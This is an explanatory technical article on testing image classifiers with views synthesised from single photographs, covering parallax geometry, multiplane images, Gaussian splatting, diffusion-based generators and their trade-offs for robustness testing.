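# Novel view synthesis as a source of realistic test images for image classifiers

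## What the test does and the ideas it rests on

Novel view synthesis means producing an image of a scene from a camera position where nobody took a photograph. It can be used to test an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows. The tester starts with a photograph that the classifier labels correctly. A view generator, the model that performs the synthesis, uses it to produce the picture that a camera a few centimetres to the left, or a little higher or closer, would have taken. The tester then gives the new picture to the classifier. If the label changes although the object is still as easy to see, the classifier has probably made an error that an ordinary photographer could encounter by accident.

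Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2021), in *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting*, ran this test on photographs and printed some of the pairs they found. Between nearby views, the label changed from macaque to baboon, rifle to flute, chair to table, and tractor to lawn mower. Some of these errors are understandable, since many people would hesitate between a macaque and a baboon. Others are harder to explain, such as two in the supplement where a nearby view of a hamster is labelled as a sweet pepper and one of a cup is labelled as a tennis ball.

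### Classifiers, ImageNet and CLIP

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. It returns a probability for each label it can give, and these probabilities add up to one. The label with the highest probability is its answer, and its top-1 accuracy is the share of test images it answers correctly. The classifier computes the probabilities with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Its makers set those numbers by running batches of labelled images through the network and adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch so that the right label gets more of the probability. This procedure doesn't require the network to represent solid objects in space. Photographs of a chair from two sides are two different grids, and the network gives them the same label only if training happens to produce that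 result.

Much of this work relies on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The standard version has 1.2 million images in 1,000 fine-grained categories, including more than a hundred dog breeds. The Inception-v3 network that Alcorn, Li and colleagues tested in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019) has a top-1 accuracy of 77.45% on ImageNet. The best of the 38 networks that Abbas and Deny compared in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (2023) reached 88.55%.

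CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), from the company OpenAI, works differently. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024) call models of this kind the backbone of many recent advances in AI. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with their captions. CLIP turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for an image and its own caption and dissimilar for an image and another image's caption. To use CLIP as a classifier, the tester writes a short caption for each category, such as "a photo of a macaque", and picks the category whose caption is closest to the image by this measure. CLIP can therefore sort pictures into ImageNet's categories without any training on ImageNet. This also means that what counts as an ordinary picture for CLIP depends on those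 400 million captioned images, and ImageNet has no special role.

### Pixel noise and camera movement

A perturbation is a small change to an input. Most research on perturbations that make classifiers fail concerns adversarial examples, which *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes as perturbations deliberately designed to test a network's sensitivity. An attacker usually adds a little noise to every pixel. Given a classifier *f* and a photograph *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker looks for a noise pattern *δ*, with no entry larger than a small limit *ε*, such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*. The lecture slides *DFO for adversarial attacks* (Royer, 2026) reproduce a standard example, a photograph of a hog that ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, labels as an airliner with high confidence. Years of work on defences have not removed the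 weakness. The attack in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (2026) reached a success rate of 100%.

Adversarial noise has to fit a particular network closely, so someone has to design it. A change of viewpoint happens by accident whenever someone photographs the same thing twice without a tripod.

Let *G*(*x*, *t*) be the picture that the view generator produces from photograph *x* when the virtual camera moves by *t*. The tester looks for a short movement *t* for which the classifier is wrong, *f*(*G*(*x*, *t*)) ≠ *y*, while a person would still label the new picture *y*. The limit now applies to the camera movement rather than to the change in pixel values, which can be large even when the movement is short. For example, a sideways step that shifts the dark edge of a table by five pixels turns a whole strip of the image from dark to light. This exceeds any limit that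 would keep pixel noise invisible, so hardening a classifier against such noise does not guarantee that it will classify the new picture correctly.

The comparison with an innocent photographer is limited because the tester looks for errors deliberately. Madan and colleagues used a search procedure, CMA-Search, that steers towards views on which the classifier does badly. Finding a misclassified view close to a correctly classified one shows that a photographer could come across such an error by accident, but how often this would happen has to be measured separately.

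### Camera parameters and the training distribution

Camera parameters are the numbers that determine a view. Madan and colleagues used ten for their computer-generated scenes: three for the camera's position, three for the point it looks at, three for the up direction, and one for the field of view, the angle the lens takes in. Moving the look-at point along the line of sight doesn't change the picture, and neither does lengthening the up vector or tilting it towards the line of sight. The ten numbers therefore give only seven degrees of freedom: three for position, two for direction, one for roll and one for field of view. For photographs, their view generator accepted only the three position numbers.

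An image is in-distribution if it comes from the same probability distribution as the classifier's training images. It is out-of-distribution if it comes from outside that distribution or is so rare within it that training could hardly have covered it. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a school bus seen from the front is in-distribution, while a school bus lying on its roof, one of the cases Alcorn and colleagues studied, is out-of-distribution.

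When a classifier fails on an out-of-distribution image, such as the overturned bus, the natural remedy is to train it on more varied pictures. A failure on an in-distribution image is harder to fix, because the training data already covered images of that kind and more of the same data may not help. Madan and colleagues claim that the errors they found are of this second kind. The claim is plausible for very small camera movements, but nobody has proved it for photographs.

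### Older tests of viewpoint

The cheapest way to imitate a moving camera is to shift, rotate or crop the flat image. According to *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), most earlier efforts to make classifiers indifferent to such changes dealt with flat transformations and left viewpoint in three dimensions less explored. What the flat image lacks is parallax, the greater shift of near objects than of far ones when the camera moves sideways. If the camera steps sideways by a distance *t*, a point at depth *Z* moves across the image by *Ft*/*Z* pixels, where *F* is the focal length in pixels. With *F* = 1,000 and a step of five centimetres, a mug half a metre away moves 100 pixels and the wall five metres away moves ten. The mug slides across the wall, covering one part of it and uncovering another. A flat shift moves mug and wall together. (Rotating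 the flat image does correspond to one real movement, a roll of the camera about its line of sight.)

A network's accuracy under flat changes to an image is a poor guide to its accuracy under changes of viewpoint. Madan and colleagues tested a network built to give the same answer wherever in the frame an object appears. On their rendered images, it kept an accuracy of 96% under flat shifts. But when they searched over camera parameters, they found a nearby view that the network mislabelled for about half of the images it had labelled correctly. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the camera has ten adjustable parameters and a shift has two, which gives the search more ways to find an error. Still, Abbas and Deny report a similar result for rotation. The Noisy Student networks they tested, whose training had included rotated images, did very well when the whole picture was rotated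 but less well when only the object was, whether in the plane of the image or out of it.

Another approach is to photograph real objects from many sides. For ObjectNet, a 2019 test set of about 50,000 pictures, paid workers photographed household objects in their own homes, following instructions about angle and background. The pictures are realistic because they are photographs, but taking them required a lot of labour. Madan and colleagues point out that researchers cannot just collect such sets from the internet, because the same object has to appear under many conditions.

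Hand-made test sets have another weakness that more money would not fix as easily. They measure average accuracy over the views someone happened to capture, but don't show whether a view that a classifier gets wrong is close to one it gets right. Abbas and Deny tested their networks on Common Objects in 3D (CO3D), a dataset of videos that workers filmed while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was on average only 5.2% lower than on ImageNetV2, which contains mostly conventional views, and four networks did nearly as well on CO3D as on ImageNetV2. Abbas and Deny suggest that the workers may not have captured the unusual angles that a computer-generated scene can cover.

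Video comes closer to the idea of a small movement. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time* (2021) compared nearby video frames, after human labellers had discarded pairs that looked too different, for instance because something had blocked the view. Both images in each pair are real, but the tester can use only the views the camera recorded and cannot request one from slightly to the side of its path.

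Computer graphics removes that restriction. Given a 3D model of an object, a tester can render it from any position and search freely among positions. Alcorn and colleagues did this in 2019 for 30 ImageNet categories that matter in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights. They first checked Inception-v3 on renders from normal angles, and it recognised 83.23% of them. They then turned and moved the objects at random. For the median object, the network classified 3.09% of the resulting images correctly. Few drivers will ever see most of those poses, so the figure mainly concerns out-of-distribution images. But in some cases, even a small turn of about eight to ten degrees changed a correct label to a wrong one.

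A drawback of rendering is that every object needs a 3D model. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 from online marketplaces and judged 30 good enough to keep. Four years later, Abbas and Deny followed the same procedure with 17 objects and remarked that no very large database of high-quality models exists. The scenes are also bare. Alcorn and colleagues set their objects against a plain background in ImageNet's average colour so that the background could not influence the label. Madan and colleagues went further in their own rendered dataset and gave every object the same plain material. These controls are sensible for an experiment, but the resulting images do not look much like the photographs a working classifier receives.

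View synthesis falls between these methods. It starts from an ordinary photograph, with real clutter, lighting and textures, and generates views from nearby camera positions. The tester needs no 3D model and no second visit to the scene, and can move the virtual camera to search for the nearby view that the classifier handles worst. ImageNet alone has over a million photographs to start from. However, the generated views may not be accurate. Unlike a renderer, which draws what is in its 3D model, a view generator has to estimate depth from one picture and invent whatever the original camera could not see.

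### Origin of the idea

Spandan Madan, Tomotake Sasaki, Tzu-Mao Li, Xavier Boix and Hanspeter Pfister, who worked at Harvard, Fujitsu, the University of California, San Diego, and MIT, released their preprint on 30 June 2021. Other researchers had already searched rendered scenes for viewpoints that cause errors. The new step was to combine such a search with a generator that works from a single photograph. The generator used multiplane images, which store a scene as a stack of flat layers. Most of the preprint concerns rendered objects, including its best-known result, that the search found an error near 71% of the images a ResNet-18 had labelled correctly. For ImageNet photographs, it gives example pairs but no success rate. The work later appeared in the NeurIPS conference programme as *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search*, and Madan,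 Sasaki and colleagues (2025) published the journal version under the same title in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Its abstract adds CO3D to the findings on natural images and reports that lighting changes produced an error in 42% of cases, up from 33% in the preprint. The classifiers that the preprint tested on photographs, ResNet-18 and CLIP, are now old. Abbas and Deny found that networks trained on very large datasets lost much less accuracy on unusual poses than others did. The best of them lost 14.5%, while the worst network in the collection lost 45.5%. Finding out how a current model behaves near a given photograph therefore requires running the test again.

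## How a nearby view is generated from a photograph

A photograph records the colour of the light that reached the camera from each direction, but not how far that light travelled. View generators differ in how they estimate this missing depth and how they fill in areas hidden in the photograph. These choices limit how far a tester can move the virtual camera and how many views they can generate during a search.

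### Parallax and disocclusion

If a camera with a focal length of *F* = 500 pixels, which covers about 53 degrees in an image 500 pixels wide, moves *t* = 5 cm to the right, the parallax formula gives a leftward shift of *Ft*/*Z* for a point at depth *Z*. An object two metres away shifts 12.5 pixels and a wall ten metres away shifts 2.5 pixels, so the object moves 10 pixels across the wall. It covers a strip of wall that was visible along its left edge and reveals a strip about 10 pixels wide along its right edge. The revealed strip, called a disocclusion, is missing from the photograph, so the generator has to synthesize its contents. On a wall ten metres away, 10 pixels correspond to 20 cm, which is wide enough for a light switch or a cat's head. Another new strip appears along the right border, where the new frame extends past the old one.

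In general, the uncovered strip is *Ft*(1/*Z*₁ − 1/*Z*₂) pixels wide, where *Z*₁ is the depth of the near object and *Z*₂ that of the background. Doubling the step doubles the strip. The distance to the near object matters far more than the distance to the background. Moving the wall back to the horizon would widen the strip only from 10 pixels to 12.5, while moving the object to half a metre from the camera would widen it to 47.5. A step that is harmless in a photograph of a bus across the street can therefore ruin a close-up of a beetle.

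Moving the camera forward enlarges the image, with nearby objects growing more than distant ones. When the camera advances by *t*, a point at depth *Z* that was *u* pixels from the centre of the image moves to *uZ*/(*Z* − *t*) pixels from it. With a 5 cm step, a point 200 pixels from the centre moves outwards by 5.1 pixels if it is two metres away and by 1.0 pixel if it is ten metres away.

Errors in the estimated depth put objects in the wrong place in the new view. If the generator places the object at 2.5 metres instead of 2, it shifts by 10 pixels instead of 12.5. If every distance is wrong by the same factor, the picture is still correct, but for a camera that moved by a different amount. Uneven errors do more harm. If a chair's seat is placed at the right depth but one of its legs too far back, the leg shifts less than the seat, and the chair looks bent in a way that no camera position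 would produce.

### Multiplane images

A multiplane image (MPI) is the stack of partly transparent layers that Madan and colleagues used for photographs. It resembles the multiplane camera used for Disney's hand-drawn films, in which painted sheets at different distances from the lens slid past each other. In *Stereo Magnification* (2018), Zhou, Tucker and colleagues trained a neural network to build such a stack from a pair of photographs. Two years later, in *Single-View View Synthesis with Multiplane Images*, Tucker and Snavely trained a network to build one from a single photograph.

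The network takes the photograph *x* and returns 32 layers, all parallel to the image plane of the original camera. At each pixel, layer *i* has a colour *c*ᵢ and an opacity *α*ᵢ between 0 (clear) and 1 (solid). If the photograph shows a macaque two metres away, the layers near that depth should be solid inside its outline and clear outside it.

The layers are spaced evenly in inverse depth, 1/*Z*, because parallax depends on that quantity. This places them closer together near the camera. In the version by Zhou and colleagues, the nearest of the 32 layers is at 1 metre, the farthest is at 100 metres, and the second-farthest is at about 24 metres. With the camera from the example above, moving 5 cm shifts neighbouring layers by 0.8 pixels relative to each other, too little to leave visible gaps. Moving 50 cm shifts them by 8 pixels, and a slanted surface that spans several layers may start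 to break into steps. Adding layers allows larger camera movements.

The network does not have to paint 32 separate pictures. It outputs the opacities and a single background picture *b*, and a fixed rule derives the colours:

*c*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*x* + (1 − *w*ᵢ)*b*, with *w*ᵢ = ∏ⱼ(1 − *α*ⱼ)

The product runs over all layers *j* in front of layer *i*, so *w*ᵢ is the fraction of light from layer *i* that gets past them to the original camera. Anything the camera could see keeps its colour from the photograph, while hidden areas take theirs from *b*, the only part of this design where the network generates content that is not in the photograph.

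To produce a new view, the renderer first warps each layer to the new camera position. Since a layer is flat, a 3 × 3 matrix called a homography does this exactly. For a pixel (*u*ₜ, *v*ₜ) of the new view, it gives the place (*u*ₛ, *v*ₛ) in the layer where the renderer should look up colour and opacity:

(*u*ₛ, *v*ₛ, 1)ᵀ ∼ *K*ₛ (*R* − **t** **n**ᵀ/*a*) *K*ₜ⁻¹ (*u*ₜ, *v*ₜ, 1)ᵀ

Here *K*ₛ and *K*ₜ hold the focal length and image centre of the original and the new camera, *R* and **t** are the rotation and translation from the new camera to the original one, **n** is the direction perpendicular to the layer, and *a* is the layer's signed distance from the new camera. The sign ∼ means equality up to a common factor, which the renderer removes by dividing by the third entry. For a sideways step without rotation, the formula reduces to the parallax formula applied to 32 depths, and each layer slides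 by *Ft*/*d*ᵢ pixels, where *d*ᵢ is its depth. The computed position rarely falls on the centre of a pixel, so the renderer blends the four nearest pixels. This softens fine detail a little across the whole picture, even where the depth is right.

The renderer then combines the warped layers from back to front, in a step called compositing. With primes marking the warped colours and opacities, the new view is

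Σᵢ *c*′ᵢ *α*′ᵢ ∏ⱼ(1 − *α*′ⱼ)

where the product again runs over the layers in front of layer *i*. Suppose that at some pixel a dark layer with brightness 0.2 and opacity 0.8 lies in front of a solid white one with brightness 1. The result is 0.2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.36. Partial opacities of this kind let the stack represent fur, soft outlines and reflections in a window, which a single depth per pixel cannot do. Nothing in the procedure is random, so the same camera position always gives the same picture.

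Training requires no measured depth, because a video shot by a camera moving through a motionless scene shows how the scene looks from many positions. Zhou and colleagues tracked the camera through property videos on YouTube and kept about 7,000 clips. Tucker and Snavely used more than 70,000 similar sequences, with over 9 million frames. For each training example, their network builds layers from one frame, and the renderer draws them from the position of another. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the drawing and the real frame. Two smaller terms in the training objective keep the depth smooth where the photograph is smooth and pull it towards the depths of points that the camera tracker located.

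Property videos show rooms, stairways and house fronts, whereas a classifier test may start from a photograph of a hamster that fills the frame. Quality scores from property videos may therefore be too favourable for such photographs.

### The unknown scale

A photograph of a room looks exactly like a photograph of a perfect half-size model taken from half the distance. A single photograph therefore can't determine absolute distances, although familiar objects in it may indicate them. Camera tracking on video likewise recovers the relative positions within a clip, but only up to an unknown common scale factor. Without a correction for this factor, training would penalise the network for layers that are correct except for their scale.

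Tucker and Snavely corrected for it by multiplying all layer depths by a number *σ*, which they computed afresh for each training example from the set *P* of tracked points:

*σ* = exp( (1/|*P*|) Σₚ (ln *D*ₚ − ln(1/*d*ₚ)) )

Here *d*ₚ is the tracked depth of point *p*, and *D*ₚ is the inverse depth from the predicted layers at the same pixel. The scale *σ* is the geometric mean of the ratios of predicted to tracked inverse depth. This correction helped more than training directly on the tracked points' depths.

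The tracked points were also used to set *σ* when the network was evaluated. A tester who starts from an ImageNet photograph must choose *σ* without such points. A view meant to be 5 cm to the left may then be 2 cm or 20 cm to the left in the real scene. The tester does know how far each part of the image moved in pixels, so pixel shifts are a safer measure of the step than centimetres.

### Blurred and stretched areas

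The usual score for a generated view is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares it with a real photograph from the same position. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and *E* is the mean squared difference between the pixels, PSNR is 10 log₁₀(1/*E*) decibels, and higher is better. Tucker and Snavely tested on pairs of video frames five frames apart and reached 26.4 dB, a typical error of about 5% of the brightness range. On the uncovered pixels alone, the score was 19.7 dB, an error of about 10%. With frames ten apart, the scores fell to 23.5 and 17.9 dB.

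An average over the whole image can hide errors at the edges of foreground objects. In one variant, every layer took its colour directly from the photograph, and the network generated none. This variant scored slightly higher over the whole image (26.8 dB) but lower on uncovered pixels (18.7 dB), and it left ugly artefacts around foreground objects. These appear because a layer behind a chair, for example, also contains a copy of the chair from the photograph, and the copy's edge shows as soon as the real chair moves aside.

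The full model avoids most of these repeated edges, but Tucker and Snavely note that it typically fills in no more than a few pixels. The 10-pixel strip from the example is at or beyond that limit. On street scenes from two cameras half a metre apart, the output became blurry in difficult areas. Stretching instead occurs when the predicted depth changes gradually at an outline where it should jump. The pixels there spread over several layers, and the camera movement pulls them apart into a smear.

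### Neural radiance fields and object reconstruction

A neural radiance field (NeRF) replaces the stack of layers with a continuous volume. It is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour *c* and a density *ρ*. To compute a pixel, the renderer follows the pixel's ray into the scene and adds up the light along it:

*C* = ∫ *T*(*s*) *ρ*(*s*) *c*(*s*) d*s*, with *T*(*s*) = exp(−∫₀ˢ *ρ*(*r*) d*r*)

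*T*(*s*) is the fraction of light from distance *s* that reaches the camera unobstructed. To compute the integral, the renderer takes samples along the ray. A sample with density *ρ* representing a segment of length *δ* has opacity 1 − exp(−*ρδ*), and these opacities turn the integral into the same sum as for a multiplane image. A NeRF is therefore similar to a multiplane image, but its layers lie wherever the renderer takes samples, and their colour can change with the viewing angle, as the highlight on a kettle does.

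A NeRF in its original form needs many photographs of one scene, taken from known positions. Fitting adjusts the network until its renderings match those photographs, and the fitted network works only for that scene. ViewFool, a method that searches for viewpoints from which a classifier fails, took about 6.5 GPU hours of fitting per object. The fitted network can render views from anywhere the photographs covered, with little need to invent missing detail. This suits a tester who can walk around an object with a camera, but not one who wants to start from ImageNet, which has one photograph of each scene.

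Single-image 3D reconstruction uses a network trained in advance rather than fitting a new model to each scene. An early system, pixelNeRF, trained on many objects and then predicted a radiance field for a new one from a single photograph. Later large reconstruction models do the same with bigger networks and more data. The virtual camera can then go all the way round the object, but the back is a guess based on similar objects. These systems mostly model the object alone, so the surroundings that made the photograph realistic have to come from another source. AdvDreamer, which tests vision-language models, builds on this kind of reconstruction.

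### Gaussian splatting

3D Gaussian splatting stores a scene as a cloud of soft, coloured ellipsoids. The renderer projects each one onto the image as a blurred oval, sorts the ovals by depth and blends them with the same compositing rule as before. This is much faster than querying a network at every point along every ray. The original 2023 method still fits the cloud to many photographs of one scene. Feed-forward versions use a trained network to predict the cloud in a single pass.

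*Sharp Monocular View Synthesis in Less Than a Second* (Mescheder, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes SHARP, a system from Apple that generates nearby views from a single photograph. SHARP first estimates two depths for each pixel, one for the visible surface and one that can represent something hidden behind it. It uses these depths to place about 1.2 million Gaussians, each described by 14 numbers for position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. A second part of the network then corrects all 14 numbers for each Gaussian.

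Training had two stages. The first used about 700,000 computer-generated scenes, with cameras at most 60 cm apart. In the second, the partly trained system rendered a nearby view of each of 2.65 million real photographs, and the network was trained to reproduce the original photograph from this slightly faulty view.

The developers compared SHARP with six other generators on six datasets that none of these systems should have had in training. They relied on LPIPS and DISTS, which compare images by their features in a trained neural network and for which lower is better. They distrusted PSNR because it penalises small shifts heavily. In their example, shifting a photograph by 1% of its size hardly changed it for a human viewer but lowered its PSNR against the original to 11.2 dB, close to the 10.7 dB of an unrecognisable average image. A generator with a small error in scale can therefore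 get a very poor PSNR even when its picture is excellent.

SHARP had the best LPIPS and DISTS on all six datasets. On WildRGBD, which is the closest to ImageNet because it shows everyday objects, SHARP's LPIPS was 0.190. A tiled multiplane method from 2023 scored 0.327, even though the developers had given it a newer depth estimator. Two older systems had a higher PSNR than SHARP on one dataset, and one of them also did on another. None of the six datasets focuses on animals, so a tester interested in macaques should check a sample of views by eye.

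SHARP reports distances in metres, but it infers this scale from the appearance of one image, as *DfD-GS* (2026) points out. A convincing photograph of a doll's house could therefore come out with the dimensions of a real house. *DfD-GS* instead uses the blur of out-of-focus areas as a physical clue to distance, which requires photographs that have such blur. According to *UniSHARP* (2026), predictors trained on ordinary perspective images also do not transfer reliably to other types of camera. *UniSHARP* extends SHARP's method to wide-angle, fisheye and panoramic pictures.

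Some recent generators use neither depth nor 3D structure. Nair, Kaza and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Transformer-Based Novel View Synthesis Models with Token Disentanglement and Synthetic Data*, cut two input photographs into patches and attach to each patch a description of the light rays passing through it. The network, a transformer like those behind language models, also receives the rays of the desired view and fills in their colours directly. It reached 30.0 dB on the property videos, compared with 27.4 dB for DepthSplat, a method that predicts Gaussians from the same kind of input. A network can apparently produce accurate views without built-in geometry, at least between two known ones. But the second photograph supplies much of the information that a single-photograph generator has to estimate, so these scores do not carry over to ImageNet.

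### Diffusion models with a camera input

The generators described so far always produce the same output from the same input. But many different images could fill the uncovered strip beside an object, and a network trained to minimise its average error tends to produce a blurry compromise between them. A diffusion model generates one of the possible images. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps until an image remains. In view synthesis, the original photograph and the desired camera position guide every step. The model therefore represents a probability distribution over images, and each run draws one image from it.

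Stable Virtual Camera (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a model often compared with others, was made by retraining the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 to produce sets of views. For each pixel, the model receives the camera's line of sight through that pixel. It accepts one to 32 photographs and can generate views far from them, such as a full orbit around an object. When the developers changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the initial noise, the model produced different backs for the same statue. A tester who wants to reproduce an error must therefore record the seed along with the camera parameters.

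The model is a poor choice for small movements from a single photograph. Its training rescaled every set of cameras to a standard size, so the length of a step has no fixed meaning when there is only one input. Gao and colleagues tried a range of scales for each test scene and kept the best one, which is possible only when the real view is available for comparison. Even so, the model reached 18.1 dB on one set of property videos, compared with 27.6 dB when it had three input photographs. They attribute the low score to the scale rather than the image quality, and the pictures do look sharp.

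The developers report worse results for humans, animals and moving textures such as water, which matters for classifier tests because ImageNet contains many animals. The model also takes as input a summary of the photograph computed by CLIP. A test of CLIP with these views would therefore use pictures generated partly from CLIP's own output, and the effect on the result is hard to predict.

More generally, diffusion models may change the texture of surfaces that are clearly visible in the original photograph. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-Fidelity Novel View Synthesis via Splatting-Guided Diffusion*, call this texture hallucination. It is a serious fault in a classifier test because some ImageNet categories differ mainly in surface detail, such as the pattern of an animal's coat. If the generator changes that pattern, the classifier may be right to assign a different label.

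Their system, SplatDiff, combines the two approaches. It estimates depth and moves the photograph's pixels to their new places, which leaves holes and some stray pixels around outlines. A video diffusion model then fills the holes and removes the stray pixels. The developers added similar stray pixels during training so that the model would learn to correct them. A final component carries fine detail from the moved pixels past the diffusion model into the finished image. In one test, adding this component raised the PSNR from 25.0 to 26.1 dB and cut the LPIPS by a third.

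Zhang and colleagues also compared several generations of single-photograph generators. On property videos with frames five apart, SplatDiff and Flash3D, a feed-forward Gaussian method, both scored about 28.5 dB. The multiplane model by Tucker and Snavely scored 27.1 dB, and ViewCrafter, a diffusion model that allows more invented content, scored 20.6 dB. By this measure, the typical pixel error for small camera movements has fallen from 4.4% of the brightness range to 3.7% since 2020. This modest gain suggests that the views in the 2021 experiment were not very crude in areas visible to the original camera. Progress has been greater in sharpness, in filling hidden areas and in handling scenes unlike the training videos.

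The newest of these systems need more photographs. *Visual Geometry Meets Diffusion for Sparse-View Novel View Synthesis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents VGGT-Diff, which used six in its tests. A separate network estimates a 3D point and a confidence value for each part of the input photographs. The system projects this information into the desired view, where it guides a video diffusion model with 14 billion parameters. In areas that no input photograph supports, the diffusion model fills in the image without this guidance. Removing the geometric information lowered the PSNR from 19.0 to 17.3 dB.

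Chen and colleagues sorted their test views by difficulty. For positions outside the range of the input cameras, the version with the most training data scored 24.2 dB on near views, 20.3 on mid-distance ones and 18.7 on far ones. Stable Virtual Camera, given the same six inputs, scored 22.3, 18.1 and 16.6. These scores can't be compared directly with the 28 dB above, because the tests used more varied scenes than the property videos. They still show that even the best current systems match the real scene less closely as the camera moves away. For a classifier test, VGGT-Diff suits short videos or photo series of an object better than single photographs.

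A diffusion model's output can also be built into a fixed 3D scene. *G4Splat* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fits a Gaussian cloud to the available photographs, uses a diffusion model to complete the unseen parts of selected views, and then refits the cloud to both the photographs and the completed views. Each camera position then gives a fixed picture, and all the pictures show the same scene. However, the diffusion model may complete the same wall differently in different views, which produces seams or floating blobs when the cloud is refitted. *G4Splat* reduces this problem by taking the colours of each region mainly from one view.

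### Choosing a generator

A test that starts from single photographs and moves the camera by a few centimetres requires little invented content, so the main strength of diffusion models is of little use. The surfaces must be faithful, and rendering must be fast because a search may try hundreds of positions around each photograph. Feed-forward Gaussian splatting currently offers the best combination of the two. Based on Mescheder and colleagues' timings on an A100, a data-centre GPU, SHARP could render 1,000 views of one photograph in about five seconds. At one run per view, Stable Virtual Camera would take 16 hours and Gen3C, a slower diffusion model from 2025, almost ten days. Diffusion models can return several views per run, which reduces the total time when the tester knows in advance which positions to request.

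Diffusion becomes worthwhile when the camera moves far enough to reveal large hidden areas. SplatDiff is a reasonable second generator even for small steps because its faults differ from SHARP's, so a classifier error that appears with both is less likely to be caused by either generator. The times in seconds or minutes in the table come from the comparison by Mescheder and colleagues.

| Generator | Input needed | Usable camera range | Cost | Same camera, same image? | Typical faults |
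|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-image MPI | One photograph | Small steps that uncover only a few pixels | Tiled version: 0.2–0.3 s per photograph, then 0.2–0.3 s per view | Yes | Blur, repeated edges, stretched outlines |
| NeRF | Many photographs of one scene from known positions | Wherever the photographs cover the scene | About 6.5 GPU hours per object in ViewFool, then rendering | Yes, after fitting | Haze and blur where photographs are few |
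| Single-image object reconstruction | One photograph of an object | All the way round the object | One network pass, then rendering | Yes, if the network makes no random choices | Guessed back, missing surroundings |
| Feed-forward Gaussians (SHARP) | One photograph | Tens of centimetres; training cameras were at most 60 cm apart | 0.9 s per photograph, then 0.004–0.022 s per view | Yes | Bent shapes from wrong depth, floating specks, soft hidden areas |
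| Transformer without 3D structure (LVSM and its successors) | Usually two photographs | Between and near the input cameras | 0.12 s per view (LVSM) | Yes | Faults copied from the inputs, smears in unseen areas |
| Camera-conditioned diffusion (Stable Virtual Camera, ViewCrafter, Gen3C) | One or more photographs | Large, including views of unseen sides | 1–14 minutes per run | Only with a fixed random seed | Repainted textures, uncertain step length |
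| Splatting with diffusion (SplatDiff) | One photograph | Small to moderate steps | 50 denoising steps per run | Only with a fixed random seed | Misplaced content from wrong depth, invented detail in hidden areas |
| Geometry-guided diffusion (VGGT-Diff) | Six photographs in the published tests | Near to far, with falling accuracy | 50 sampling steps of a 14-billion-parameter model | Only with a fixed random seed | Drift from the real scene where no photograph gives support |

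## Which changes can be generated and which cannot

A tester can change almost everything in a rendered scene. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, another version of the preprint that introduced the test, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) placed one to four lights in each scene and described each light with 11 numbers: three for its position, three for the point it shines at, two for its size and three for its colour. With the ten camera parameters, a scene with four lights has 54 adjustable numbers. For ImageNet photographs, they could adjust only three offsets for the camera's position. The look-at point, up direction, field of view and lighting were fixed.

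A tester can close some of these gaps by adding the missing controls in a few lines of code. Others exist because a single photograph doesn't contain the necessary information.

| Change | How to produce it from one photograph | What has to be guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Small step sideways, up or forward | View generator | Depth and narrow uncovered strips |
| Turning the camera on the spot | Homography applied to the photograph | A strip along the border |
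| Roll | Rotation of the flat image | The corners |
| Narrower field of view | Crop and enlarge | Nothing, but resolution falls |
| Wider field of view | Painting beyond the frame, or starting from a crop | Everything outside the frame, or nothing if the test starts from a crop |
| Overall exposure and colour balance | Multiplying each colour channel by a constant | Detail in pure white or black areas |
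| Reflections that shift with the camera | View generator that places them at the right depth | Depth of the reflected scene |
| Far side of an object | Object reconstruction or diffusion | The whole far side |
| New pose of an animal or person | Image editing, since no camera parameter covers it | Body shape and hidden parts |
| Switching or dimming a visible lamp | Relighting model | Shape, surface colour and the lamp's share of the light |
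| Light from a new direction | Relighting model | The same, plus shadows from objects outside the frame |

### Turning, rolling and cropping

When a camera turns about its own centre, the same rays of light reach it as before but land elsewhere in the image, so there is no parallax and nothing hidden comes into view. Wang, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *WildRelight*, used this fact to find their camera's centre. They slid the camera back and forth on its mount until turning it no longer shifted a nearby object, such as a lamppost, against a distant one.

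The layer formula gives the same result. When the camera turns without moving, **t** = 0 and the term containing the layer's distance *a* disappears. If the focal length also stays the same, the matrix becomes *K R K*⁻¹. All 32 layers move identically, so depth has no effect and the tester can apply the matrix directly to the photograph. To both move and turn the camera, the tester generates the view from the new position and applies the matrix to that view.

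The extra work is worthwhile because Madan and colleagues found their networks most sensitive to the camera's position and the point it is aimed at, and the three offsets cover only the position. If the earlier camera with *F* = 500 pixels moves 5 cm to the right, turning it 1.4 degrees to the left brings an object two metres away back to the centre. This turn moves the middle of the picture by 12.5 pixels but the left and right borders by 15 to 16, so shifting the whole picture by a single amount would only approximate it.

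The further the camera turns, the more of the new view falls outside the original photograph. A five-degree turn leaves an empty strip 52 pixels wide in an image 500 pixels across. The benchmark in *CameraEditor* (2026), a system that edits photographs to match new camera settings, leaves out turns to the left and right because large ones require so much new content that the task becomes outpainting, the extension of a picture beyond its frame. Testers can avoid the problem by keeping turns small and cropping out the empty strip, provided they crop the starting photograph equally tightly.

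Roll about the line of sight is even easier to generate, because *K R K*⁻¹ is then an ordinary rotation of the flat image about its centre, and only the corners go missing. The rendered scenes used every possible roll, including upside-down cameras. A hand-held camera tilts by a few degrees, which is a more sensible limit for photographs.

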